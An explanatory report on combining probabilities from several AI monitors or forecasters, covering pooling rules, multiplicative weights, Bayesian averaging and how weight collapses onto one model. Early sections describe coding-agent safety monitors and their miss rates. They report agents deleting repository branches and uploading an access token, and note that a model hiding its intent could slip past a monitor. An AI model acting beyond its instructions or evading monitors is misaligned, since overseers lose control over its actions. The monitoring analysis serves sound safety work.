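# Letting One Confident Model Dominate When Combining AI Monitors or Forecasters

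## What are AI monitors and forecasters, and how are their outputs combined?

An AI monitor is an AI system or classifier that scores another system's inputs, outputs or actions for danger. An AI forecaster is a language model, together with its prompt and tools, that gives a probability for a future event. A monitor's score can also be a probability, such as the probability that an action is an attack. A developer who runs several monitors or several forecasters has to combine their probabilities into one. Most methods give each model a non-negative weight, which is its share of influence in the combined answer, and the weights sum to one.

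### A monitor for a coding agent

Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a language model that writes software by editing files and running commands on a user's computer, largely on its own. Some of those commands can do lasting damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, inside the company, the agent once misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another time uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

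In auto mode, a language model serves as a classifier that checks each potentially harmful action before it runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive excuse cannot affect the verdict. A fast filter first allows the action or flags it for blocking. If the action is flagged, the model reviews the same material again with written reasoning, and blocks the action only if it reaches the same verdict.

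Such a monitor can be measured by its miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% is a rough figure because the sample is small. To add an example, an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice and label it.

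Later tests on other material found lower miss rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, missing 11%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's similar monitor for its coding agent, Codex, missed just under 10% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. A miss rate of about 10% is therefore realistic for a current monitor of this type, at least against actions that nobody designed to defeat it.

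Many monitors return a number instead of a yes or no. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) used monitors that give each agent session a suspicion score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a higher probability that a human should look at it. The developer chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, say 5%, runs the monitor on harmless sessions, and sets the alarm threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed. A suspicion score divided by 100 can serve as a probability if it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities closely match how often the events occur.

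Developers have a good reason to run more than one monitor: different monitors can read different evidence. A classifier that looks only at actions can catch an agent whose written reasoning hides its purpose, while a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can catch a plan whose individual steps look innocent. Anthropic treats the two approaches as complementary. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their monitor offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intent, since such a model could submit a request that looks benign, and they want other kinds of monitoring alongside it.

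### A forecaster with a search tool

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater. It answers yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether people will widely blame an AI cyberattack for a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster in a G20 country before a given date. A language model searches the news, uses what it finds to choose further searches, and then gives a probability. Ten copies do this separately for each question. A supervisor model then looks for points on which the ten disagree and runs more searches to settle them. If the supervisor has high confidence in a revised forecast, the system uses that forecast; otherwise, it uses the simple average of the ten. Finally, the system moves the result away from 0.5, because language models tend to hedge.

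The system uses ten copies because single runs are unstable. A run can miss a key article, start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events happened in the past), or produce an outlying answer by chance. A developer can also combine different models, whose errors may differ more than those of ten runs of one model.

### How a forecast earns its score

Comparing forecasters requires a score. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) names the Brier score and the logarithmic score as the common choices for event probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This report expresses the logarithmic score as log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, measured in nats.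 Lower is better for both.

Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8. If it rains, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the log loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22 nats. If it stays dry, the Brier score is 0.8² = 0.64 and the log loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61 nats, because the forecaster gave dry weather a probability of 0.2. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of about 0.69 nats every time.

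The Brier score and log loss treat confident mistakes differently. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Its log loss is 4.61 nats, but log loss has no maximum, and a wrong forecast of exactly 1 has an infinite log loss. Both scores also apply to a monitor once someone has established whether the action was an attack. If the monitor answers only yes or no, its answers must first be converted to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because treating "no" as zero would make its log loss infinite the first time it missed an attack.

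Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. If an event has true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so it is lowest at p = q. The expected log loss, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q.

The Brier score also shows why averaging helps. Suppose two runs give forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while their average forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. The gap of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the event had not happened. Averaging therefore beats picking a run at random, and its advantage grows as the runs disagree more. In a test on 498 questions, Alur and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.1182 for a single run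 and 0.1140 for the plain average of ten. But the average does not always beat the best run. In the example above, the 0.9 forecast scored 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the average. If a developer could tell in advance which model would be best, it would make sense to give that model more weight.

### Pools and weights

The simplest way to combine probabilities is the linear pool, a weighted average:

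p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The log-odds pool averages on another scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so that 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of ln 4, about 1.39. The pool takes the weighted average of the models' log-odds and converts the result back into a probability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

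With equal weights, averaging the models' log-odds gives the same answer as taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for "yes", doing the same for "no", and rescaling the two results so that they sum to one (Douven, 2026, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*).

The median is the middle value when the forecasts are sorted. It is normally unweighted, and a single extreme forecast cannot move it far. For that reason, the system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), which estimates whether company takeovers will go through, samples its model five times and uses the median.

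These rules can give quite different answers. For three forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.99 with equal weights, the linear pool gives 0.76, the log-odds pool gives 0.88 and the median gives 0.70.

The weights can be fixed or learned. Fixed weights do not depend on how the models have performed, and are usually equal. Learned weights are based on past outputs and what then happened. For example, Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecasts with prices on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. The mixture with the lowest Brier score on 1,610 questions had a weight of 0.33 on the system and 0.67 on the market price. Even with that many questions, the weights were uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.47 for the system's weight.

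Douven took a less restricted approach with 15 language models. He fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to their estimates on 160 older questions and then applied it to 94 newer ones. Its coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one, so they are weights only in a loose sense. Other methods, such as multiplicative weights and Bayesian model averaging, update the weights each time an outcome becomes known.

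A list of weights does not show at a glance how many models are really contributing. The effective number of models does: it is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Three models with equal weights have an effective number of 3. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it falls to about 2.6. For weights of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 the calculation is

1 / (0.97² + 0.02² + 0.01²) = 1 / 0.9414 ≈ 1.06

So a pool of three models with those weights acts, for most purposes, like a single model. The formula is a special case of Kish's effective sample size, a measure from survey statistics. Yang (2026) notes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that researchers have also applied this measure to panels of language models. It measures only how evenly the weights are spread, so three equally weighted copies of the same model have an effective number of 3, even if they always give the same answer and therefore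 add nothing to one another.

### Defence in depth

Developers want monitors to be accurate on average, but they also want a dangerous action that gets past one safeguard to be caught by another. Using several safeguards in this way is called defence in depth. The idea is much older than language models. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of nuclear plants, which have surveillance and emergency procedures in addition to reliable normal operation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply it to AI, drawing on the engineering of safety-critical computer systems. They argue that nobody can yet understand the inside of an AI component well enough to guarantee its behaviour, so engineers should trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards. The *International AI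 Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a typical arrangement that combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors.

Layered safeguards can miss fewer attacks together than any one of them does alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if safeguards fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Yang gives an example with two checks on an agent's actions, a set of fixed rules that misses 13.4% of the actions it should block and a language model that misses 10.5%. If the two fail independently, about 1.4% of those actions get past both. The actual rate is higher if the safeguards tend to miss the same attacks. Dung and Mai describe the extreme case, in which ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time but always together, so the whole set also fails 10% of the time.

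If three monitors each miss 10% of attacks, their misses are independent, and any one of them can raise the alarm, an attack goes undetected only when all three miss it. That happens for 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But false alarms also increase. If each monitor independently flags 0.4% of harmless actions, the three together flag about 1.2%.

Suppose the developer combines the three scores in a linear pool with weights of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and the alarm sounds when the combined score reaches 0.5. During one attack, the first monitor gives a score of 0.05 and the other two give 0.99. The combined score is 0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.99, or about 0.08, so the alarm doesn't sound. With equal weights, the combined score would be about 0.68 and the alarm would sound.

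Together, the two lightly weighted monitors can add at most 0.03 to the combined score, so they change the decision only when the first monitor's score is between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. The first monitor misses 10% of attacks, and outside that range the pool misses the same ones, even though the developer is still paying to run all three monitors.

A rule that learns weights from past performance can give one model nearly all the weight without the developer choosing to do so. When does a better record justify this, and what does the pool lose as a result?

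## Why do multiplicative weights and Bayesian averaging end up trusting one model?

After each outcome, both methods multiply every model's weight by a number that depends on how well the model predicted it, so small advantages compound. The ratio between two models' weights grows exponentially with the gap between their total losses, and that gap tends to widen as the record gets longer. A model with a slightly lower average loss therefore ends up with nearly all the weight. Even when two models are equally good, one of them often ends up with nearly all the weight.

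### Origins of the multiplicative rule

The rule comes from research in the late 1980s on how to use a pool of prediction algorithms without knowing which is good. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, built on the older halving algorithm, which takes a majority vote among the algorithms that have made no mistakes so far and drops any algorithm at its first mistake. If one of N algorithms is perfect, the vote is wrong at most log₂ N times, because each wrong vote removes at least half of the remaining algorithms. If none is perfect, the method eventually drops them all.

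Littlestone and Warmuth's rule instead multiplies an algorithm's voting weight by a fixed factor below one when the algorithm errs, so a single mistake need not eliminate it. They proved that the weighted vote makes at most a constant times (log N + m) mistakes, where m is the number made by the best algorithm in the pool. The result holds for any sequence of items, even one chosen by an opponent.

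DeSantis, Markowsky and Wegman had already analysed Bayesian averaging under log loss in a similar way. Vovk (1997), in *Competitive On-line Linear Regression*, describes both methods as special cases of the Aggregating Algorithm, a more general rule that Vovk proposed in 1990. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extended the weighted vote to any loss between 0 and 1 and called their version Hedge. Their example is a gambler who splits each race's stake among several friends according to how well each has been doing, hoping to do nearly as well as if all the money had gone to the luckiest friend.

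### How Hedge updates the weights

Hedge starts with a set of weights, usually equal. For each item it combines the models' answers using the current weights, waits for the outcome, and computes each model's loss ℓ. It then multiplies each weight by e^(−ηℓ), where η is the learning rate, and divides all the weights by their sum so that they again add up to one:

new wᵢ = wᵢ e^(−ηℓᵢ) / (w₁e^(−ηℓ₁) + … + wₙe^(−ηℓₙ))

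Freund and Schapire write the factor as β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1, which is the same rule with β = e^(−η).

To see where the weights go, take two models, A and B, and divide A's new weight by B's. The denominator is the same for both, so it cancels:

new w_A / w_B = (old w_A / w_B) × e^(η(ℓ_B − ℓ_A))

Each further item multiplies the ratio by another factor of this kind, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If the two models started with equal weights, and L_A and L_B are their total losses so far, then

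ln(w_A / w_B) = η(L_B − L_A)

The log of the ratio of two models' weights equals the learning rate times the gap between their cumulative losses. Nothing else in the record affects the ratio, so a pair of excellent models gets the same weights as a pair of poor ones with the same gap, and the order of the items makes no difference.

The models' relative weights depend on the gap in their total loss, which keeps growing even if the gap in average loss stays the same. If model A's loss is lower than model B's by an average of δ per item, then after T items their totals differ by δT, and A's weight relative to B's has grown by a factor of e^(ηδT), where η is the learning rate. If η is fixed, any lasting difference in average loss eventually gives one model nearly all the weight.

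### Bayesian averaging is the same rule

Bayesian model averaging is equivalent to Hedge on log loss with a learning rate of 1. Bayesian averaging starts with a prior probability for each model. After an outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by p, the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the results to sum to one. The model's log loss on that item is −ln p, so Hedge with a learning rate of 1 would multiply its weight by e^(−1 × (−ln p)), which is also p. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) rederive this identity in *Bayesian Ensembling* and credit it to Vovk.

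Suppose forecaster A gives an event a probability of 0.8, forecaster B gives it 0.5, and their weights are equal. If the event happens, the weights become 0.8/1.3 and 0.5/1.3, or about 0.62 and 0.38. If each forecaster gives the same probability as before to a second event, and that event does not happen, the weights are multiplied by 0.2 and 0.5 and rescaled to about 0.39 and 0.61.

A weight of 0.61 on B means different things in the two methods. In Hedge, it is only B's share of influence, and the analysis requires no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. In Bayesian averaging, it is the probability that B is the true model, assuming that one of the models in the pool is true.

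### How quickly the weight moves

A gap of 0.02 nats per item is small. It is the difference between a forecaster that typically gives a probability of 0.600 to what happens and one that typically gives 0.612. Under Bayesian averaging, with two models that start equal, it has these effects:

| Items | Gap in total log loss (nats) | Weight ratio | Better model's weight | Effective number of models |
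|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 1.65 |
| 100 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 1.27 |
| 230 | 4.6 | 99 to 1 | 99% | 1.02 |
| 500 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% | 1.00 |

A gap this large can arise between two monitors even when the record contains no attacks. If one monitor gives every harmless session a probability of 0.01 of being an attack and another gives 0.03, their log losses per session are −ln 0.99 and −ln 0.97, about 0.010 and 0.030 nats. After 500 harmless sessions, the weight ratio is about 27,000 to 1.

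The ratio takes just as long to reverse. If the weaker model in the table became the better one after item 500, again by 0.02 nats per item, it would need another 500 items to regain equal weight. On a computer it may never regain it, because, as Waxman and colleagues point out, a weight can become so small that the machine rounds it to zero, and no later multiplication can raise it again.

### A slower learning rate

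Freund and Schapire's recommended learning rate is much lower than 1. It depends on the number of models N and the number of items T, which the developer has to know or guess in advance:

η = ln(1 + √(2 ln N / T))

With two models and 500 items, the learning rate is about 0.05. Suppose the models' Brier scores, which lie between 0 and 1, differ by 0.02 per item. The total gap is again 10, but the log of the weight ratio is now only about 0.51. The better model therefore has about 1.7 times the other's weight, or 63% of the total.

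A lower rate delays concentration but does not prevent it. The recommended rate falls as 1/√T while the total gap grows as T, so the product of the two still grows as √T. With the same gap per item, the better model needs a record of about 38,000 items to finish with 99% of the weight, compared with 230 items at a rate of 1 on log loss.

The low rate also comes with a weak guarantee. Freund and Schapire prove that Hedge's total loss exceeds the best model's by at most √(2T ln N) + ln N, which is about 27 for N = 2 models and T = 500 items. In the example, the worse model's total loss is only 10 higher than the better one's, so a developer who used the worse model throughout would still be within the bound. The rate has to be low because the proof covers any sequence of losses between 0 and 1.

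The Brier score and log loss are curved, which allows faster learning. On the Brier score, a fixed learning rate of 0.5 keeps the linear pool's total score within 2 ln N of the best model's, however long the record. At that rate, the gap of 10 gives a weight ratio of about 148 to 1. The same forecasts and outcomes can therefore produce weights of 63% and 37%, or of 99.3% and 0.7%, depending on the learning rate.

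### What the rule guarantees

For log loss, a learning rate of 1 gives a stronger guarantee. If the N models start with equal priors, the Bayesian pool's total log loss exceeds that of the best single model by at most ln N.

A financial analogy that Kalnishkan (2009) uses for this family of methods makes the proof easy to follow. A fund starts with one dollar, splits it equally among N accounts, one for each model, and never moves money between them. After each outcome, the fund multiplies each account by the probability that its model gave to what happened. An account's share of the total is then its model's Bayesian weight. Each step multiplies the fund's total by the weighted average of those probabilities, which is the probability that the linear pool gave to the outcome.

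At the end, the fund's total is the product of all the probabilities the pool gave. It can't be less than the amount in the best model's account, which is 1/N times the product of that model's probabilities. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns products into total log losses and gives

L_pool ≤ L_best + ln N

For three models ln N is 1.1 nats, and for a thousand it is 6.9. These are totals for the whole record, so over 500 items a pool of three models loses an average of at most 0.0022 nats per item compared with the best of them. The developer doesn't need to know which model is best or assume anything about where the outcomes come from. Few other methods guarantee this much while requiring so little, which helps explain why people use this one.

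The amount by which the pool falls short of the best model is its regret. Waxman and colleagues show that the bound comes from an exact equation:

regret = ln(posterior weight of the best model / prior weight of the best model)

At each step, the update rule multiplies the best model's weight by the probability that model gave to the outcome divided by the probability the pool gave. The product of these ratios over the whole record is the model's final weight divided by its initial weight, and the log of that product is the pool's total log loss minus the model's.

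Suppose there are three models with equal priors. When the best model's weight has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, the pool's regret so far is ln 1.5, or about 0.41 nats. When that weight is nearly 1, the regret is about ln 3, or 1.10 nats. It then stops growing as long as the same model stays ahead, because weight collapse has made the pool's forecasts practically the same as that model's.

The equation also puts a lower bound on the regret. With equal priors, the best model so far always has a posterior weight of at least 1/N, its starting weight, so the regret is never negative. The Bayesian pool therefore can't have a lower total log loss than its best member, however varied its members are.

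### Why the best single model is a low benchmark

Averaging can do better than that, and a developer who combines several models usually hopes it will. Suppose forecasters A and B have opposite strengths. On odd-numbered questions, A gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3. On even-numbered questions, the numbers are reversed. Each forecaster has an average log loss of 0.65 nats. A pool with fixed equal weights gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.6 every time, so its log loss is 0.51 nats.

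Bayesian averaging, starting from equal weights, also gives 0.6 on the first question. A did better on that question, so A's weight rises to 0.75 for the next one, on which B is better. The pool's next probability is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.45. The product of 0.6 and 0.45 is 0.27, the same as each forecaster's own product, 0.9 × 0.3. The weights then return to 0.5 each and the cycle repeats. Over 500 questions the Bayesian pool loses about 72 nats compared with the equal mixture, even though its weights never collapse. Its regret against the best single model never exceeds ln 1.5, about 0.41 nats, and returns to zero after every second question.

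The guarantee is correct, but its benchmark is the best single model. The best fixed mixture can outperform that model by an amount that grows with every item, and the guarantee doesn't limit this difference.

Waxman and colleagues show geometrically that Bayesian averaging in effect searches for the weights that minimise the weighted sum of the models' total log losses, w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ. This sum is a weighted average of fixed numbers, so unless models tie, it is lowest when all the weight is on the model with the lowest loss. Methods such as stacking instead score the mixture's own predictions, and the weights that minimise that loss can keep several models in use.

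The problem extends beyond Bayesian averaging. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) considers all methods that score each model separately and then turn the scores into weights with an exponential. One example is weighting by the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. As data accumulate, all of these methods tend to concentrate the weight on the single best model, even when a mixture would predict better.

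### When one of the models is true

If one model in the pool is the process that generates the outcomes, a developer should want the weight to concentrate on it. No mixture can have a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities, and Bayesian averaging concentrates its weight on the true model as data accumulate, provided the data can distinguish it from the others.

In that case the posterior weights can also be trusted. Suppose A is true. The ratio p_B/p_A for the next outcome then has an expected value of 1, because each outcome occurs with A's probability, so A's probabilities cancel and leave the sum of B's probabilities, which is 1. The same is true of the ratio for the whole record. Since this ratio is never negative, the probability that it reaches 99 is at most 1/99. With equal priors, the false model B gets 99% of the weight only when the ratio reaches 99, which happens in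 at most about 1% of records of any given length.

AI monitors and forecasters do not satisfy this condition. A language model that reads some news articles and gives a candidate a 0.7 probability of winning is not the process that decides the election, and a classifier's suspicion score is not the process that makes a coding agent misbehave. These pools contain only misspecified models, which are all wrong but to different degrees.

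### When every model is wrong

Statisticians usually measure how wrong a model is by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the model's expected log loss minus that of the true probabilities. The second term is the same for every model, so ranking models by divergence gives the same order as ranking them by expected log loss.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior still concentrates when no model is true. For a finite pool with independent, similar items, it concentrates on the model with the lowest expected log loss. If the pool includes a true model, the posterior settles on that model alone, but Berk found that without one, more than one model may share the posterior probability, and their shares need not settle to fixed values. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in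 *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much larger families of models. When no model is true, the posterior concentrates near the members closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

These theorems hold only under conditions that ordinary problems can violate. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated linear regression problems in which the models assumed constant noise but the noise in the data varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to ever more complex models instead of settling on a good one. They fix this by raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power, which they also call the learning rate. In Hedge, this corresponds to changing the learning rate from 1 to another value.

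Even where the theorems hold, they describe what happens over very long records. A developer with a few hundred forecasting questions or monitored sessions needs to know whether the model that now has most of the weight is the better one.

### Equally wrong models

Yang and Zhu (2018) studied this problem in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* because of a puzzle in evolutionary biology. When biologists use Bayesian methods to infer the family tree of a group of species from genetic sequences, they often get a probability near 100% for one tree. But changing the assumptions or the choice of species can give a conflicting tree nearly 100%.

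Their simplest example is a fair coin and two wrong models of it, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. The models are equally wrong, and no number of tosses provides evidence for one over the other. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. A surplus of 12 heads gives odds of 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, whether it comes from 20 tosses or 20 million.

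A surplus of 12 heads or 12 tails is ordinary in a long series, since the standard deviation of heads minus tails is about 32 for 1,000 tosses. Yang and Zhu calculate that neither model has more than 99% of the weight in 28% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, 9% of datasets of 10,000 and 0.9% of datasets of a million. In the rest, one model has over 99%, and it is equally likely to be either one, so more data make the posterior more extreme without making it more informative.

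The equal mixture of the two models gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct. Bayesian averaging with equal priors starts with this forecast and then moves away from it. Each wrong model has an expected log loss of 0.714 nats per toss, against 0.693 for the mixture, so moving away eventually raises the expected loss by about 0.02 nats per toss.

Yang and Zhu find that this polarisation occurs whenever two models, each fitted as well as possible, are equally wrong but make different predictions. If the models' predictions become indistinguishable, their weights vary from one dataset to another but do not all go to zero or one. Two forecasters that always give identical answers keep their initial weights.

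When one model is only slightly better than the other, Yang and Zhu write that the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable". If they replace the 0.4 model with one that gives heads a probability of 0.42, the new model is less wrong than the 0.6 model and eventually gets all the weight. But after 1,000 tosses, the 0.6 model still has over 99% of the weight in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of this is above 1% for every record length from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

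This happens only when the models err in opposite directions. If the candidates give heads probabilities of 0.40 and 0.42, both too low, the less wrong model comes to dominate without such reversals. The problem most affects forecasters that make different kinds of mistakes, which are also the ones most worth combining.

Yang and Zhu discuss the objection that the user is at fault for leaving the true model out of the comparison. This is partly fair in the coin example, where adding a fair-coin model with its own prior probability would remove the paradox. But nobody can add the true process behind world events or AI misbehaviour to a pool. Yang and Zhu also regard extreme sensitivity to the assumed model as undesirable in any method of inference.

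### The same random walk in a pool of forecasters

In the coin example, the log-odds between the models follow a random walk with steps of ln 1.5, about 0.41 nats. The log-odds between real forecasters behave in much the same way, though the steps vary in size. Suppose two forecasters have the same expected log loss, and the difference between their losses on a single item has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. If the items are independent, the standard deviation of the log-odds after n items is 0.5 × √n.

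After 400 items, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 10 nats. One model holds over 99% of the weight whenever the log-odds are more than 4.6 nats from zero, which has a probability of about 65%. After 10,000 items, the standard deviation is 50 nats and the probability is about 93%. The average gap per item shrinks towards zero, as expected for equally good models, but the weights depend on the total gap.

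If one forecaster is better by an expected 0.02 nats per item, with the same standard deviation of 0.5, the expected total gap after 500 items is 10 nats, the same gap that gave 22,000 to 1. The standard deviation of that total is about 11 nats. The better forecaster therefore has about a 69% chance of holding over 99% of the weight, and the worse one has about a 10% chance. The worse forecaster's chance doesn't fall below 1% until the record has about 2,900 items.

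An ordinary significance test on those 500 items would be inconclusive. If the observed average gap is 0.02 nats, it is smaller than its standard error, which is 0.5/√500, or about 0.022. Bayesian averaging still gives odds of 22,000 to 1 from the same data.

Bayes' rule compares the hypothesis that A's probabilities are exactly right with the hypothesis that B's are, and one can fit the record far better than the other even if both are false. The significance test instead checks whether A's average lead would probably persist on new items. If A were the true model, a standard deviation of 0.5 nats would normally go with an expected lead of about 0.125 nats per item, half the square of the standard deviation. A lead of only 0.02 nats with so much variation is a sign that neither model is true.

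*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich et al., 2020) describes the same conflict in published research. It reports that the posterior often concentrates on one model when other measures of fit or forecasting ability don't strongly favor any model, and that a moderate change in the data can move it to another model. The paper documents this overconfidence in two high-profile applications, one in economics and one in neuroscience.

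Weight can concentrate even more on one forecaster when questions share causes. A single election result may settle ten questions at once, but Bayesian averaging counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence if it simply multiplies the probabilities. In the extreme case, 500 questions form 50 groups of ten, and the difference between two forecasters' losses is identical for every question in a group. The standard deviation of the log-odds then rises from 11 to 35 nats. If the two forecasters are equally good, the probability that one of them holds over 99% of the weight rises from 68% to 90%.

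### Weight collapse among model-written programs

Weight can also concentrate on one model after very few observations. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined a system in which a language model reads a description of a prediction problem and writes many small statistical models for it as computer programs. Standard software fits each program to the data, and the system then combines the programs' predictions by Bayesian averaging. Statisticians call a situation "M-open" when none of the candidate models is the true process, and Bhide and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect a language model to write the true one.

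The three tasks were to predict the expected annual losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland flooding and wildfires. For each task, the language model Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote 250 programs. The researchers removed duplicates and programs that did not run properly, fitted the rest to 20 counties, and tested the combined predictions on 10 others. They compared the Bayesian weights with weights from a form of stacking, which they chose for its predictive score on counties left out of the fitting.

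| Task | Largest Bayesian weight | Stacking weights | Effective number under stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | 1.58 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | 1.94 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | 1.80 |

Under Bayesian averaging, one program had practically all the weight in every task. A weight of 0.998 is about 500 times the combined weight of the other programs, a lead of 6.2 nats. With only 20 observations, that requires an average lead of about 0.3 nats per county, fifteen times the gap in the earlier example. Gaps this large are plausible because disaster losses vary enormously between counties. A program can give an unusually large loss almost no probability, so a few counties with such losses can decide the weights.

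The two methods sometimes favoured different programs. In the hurricane task, stacking gave almost nothing to the program that had all the Bayesian weight. In the wildfire task, the Bayesian favourite received only a third of the stacking weight. Yet the predictions scored about the same. The measure was the log of the probability density that the pool gave to the held-out counties, for which higher is better:

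| Task | Score under Bayesian averaging | Change with stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | −5.983 | 0.016 lower |
| Inland flood | −370.340 | none |
| Wildfire | −177.922 | 0.025 higher |

The hurricane result is the most informative because Bayesian averaging treated one program as practically certain, yet a mixture that almost left it out predicted nearly as well. The Bayesian weight therefore greatly overstated how much better that program was for prediction. Ten test counties per task are too few to establish which method predicts better. The very low flood score suggests that both pools relied on programs that fitted some of the test counties badly.

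Stacking also concentrated its weight on a few programs. Its effective number of models, calculated from the published weights, stayed below 2 in all three tasks, although each pool started with 250 programs. This may be partly because Bhide and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the stacking weights towards the Bayesian ones. Twenty observations also give any method little basis for dividing weight among hundreds of candidates, many of which may make similar predictions.

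## How does a model's confidence give it more say?

Bayesian averaging gives a model more weight when its confident forecasts come true. A confident model can also dominate a log-odds pool without extra weight, because probabilities very close to 0 or 1 have log-odds very far from zero.

### Confidence and learned weights

Suppose forecasters A and B always favour the same outcome, but A gives it a probability of 0.99 and B gives it 0.90. Each time that outcome happens, Bayesian averaging multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. If they start with equal weights and are right 50 times in a row, the ratio reaches 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1. A then has over 99% of the weight, even though B was right just as often.

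When the favoured outcome does not happen, A has given the actual outcome a probability of 0.01 and B has given it 0.10, so the ratio of A's weight to B's falls by a factor of 10. One miss after the 50 successes leaves the ratio at about 12 to 1, so A still has about 92% of the weight.

One miss cancels about 24 successes. Which forecaster wins in the long run therefore depends on s, the share of questions on which the favoured outcome happens. The log of the weight ratio changes by an average of

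s ln 1.1 − (1 − s) ln 10

per question. This is zero when s = ln 10 / (ln 10 + ln 1.1), or about 0.96. If the success rate is above 96%, A eventually gets nearly all the weight. If it is below 96%, B does.

A success rate below that level can easily go unnoticed in a short record. Suppose A's true rate is 95%, so that B is the better forecaster. There is still an 8% chance that A has no misses in 50 questions, and a 28% chance that A is ahead at that point. A needs only 49 straight successes to reach 99% of the weight, but it would take 74 to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that A's success rate is above the break-even point.

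Raising a forecast above 0.99 adds little weight and risks a large loss. A forecaster that gave 0.999 each time would lead B by 185 to 1 after 50 successes, but its first miss would divide its weight relative to B by 100. Its break-even success rate would be 97.8%.

Much of this effect comes from log loss. If the developer instead used Hedge on the Brier score with a learning rate of 0.5, A would have only 56% of the weight after 50 successes. The break-even rate would be 94.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

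### Extreme scores in a log-odds pool

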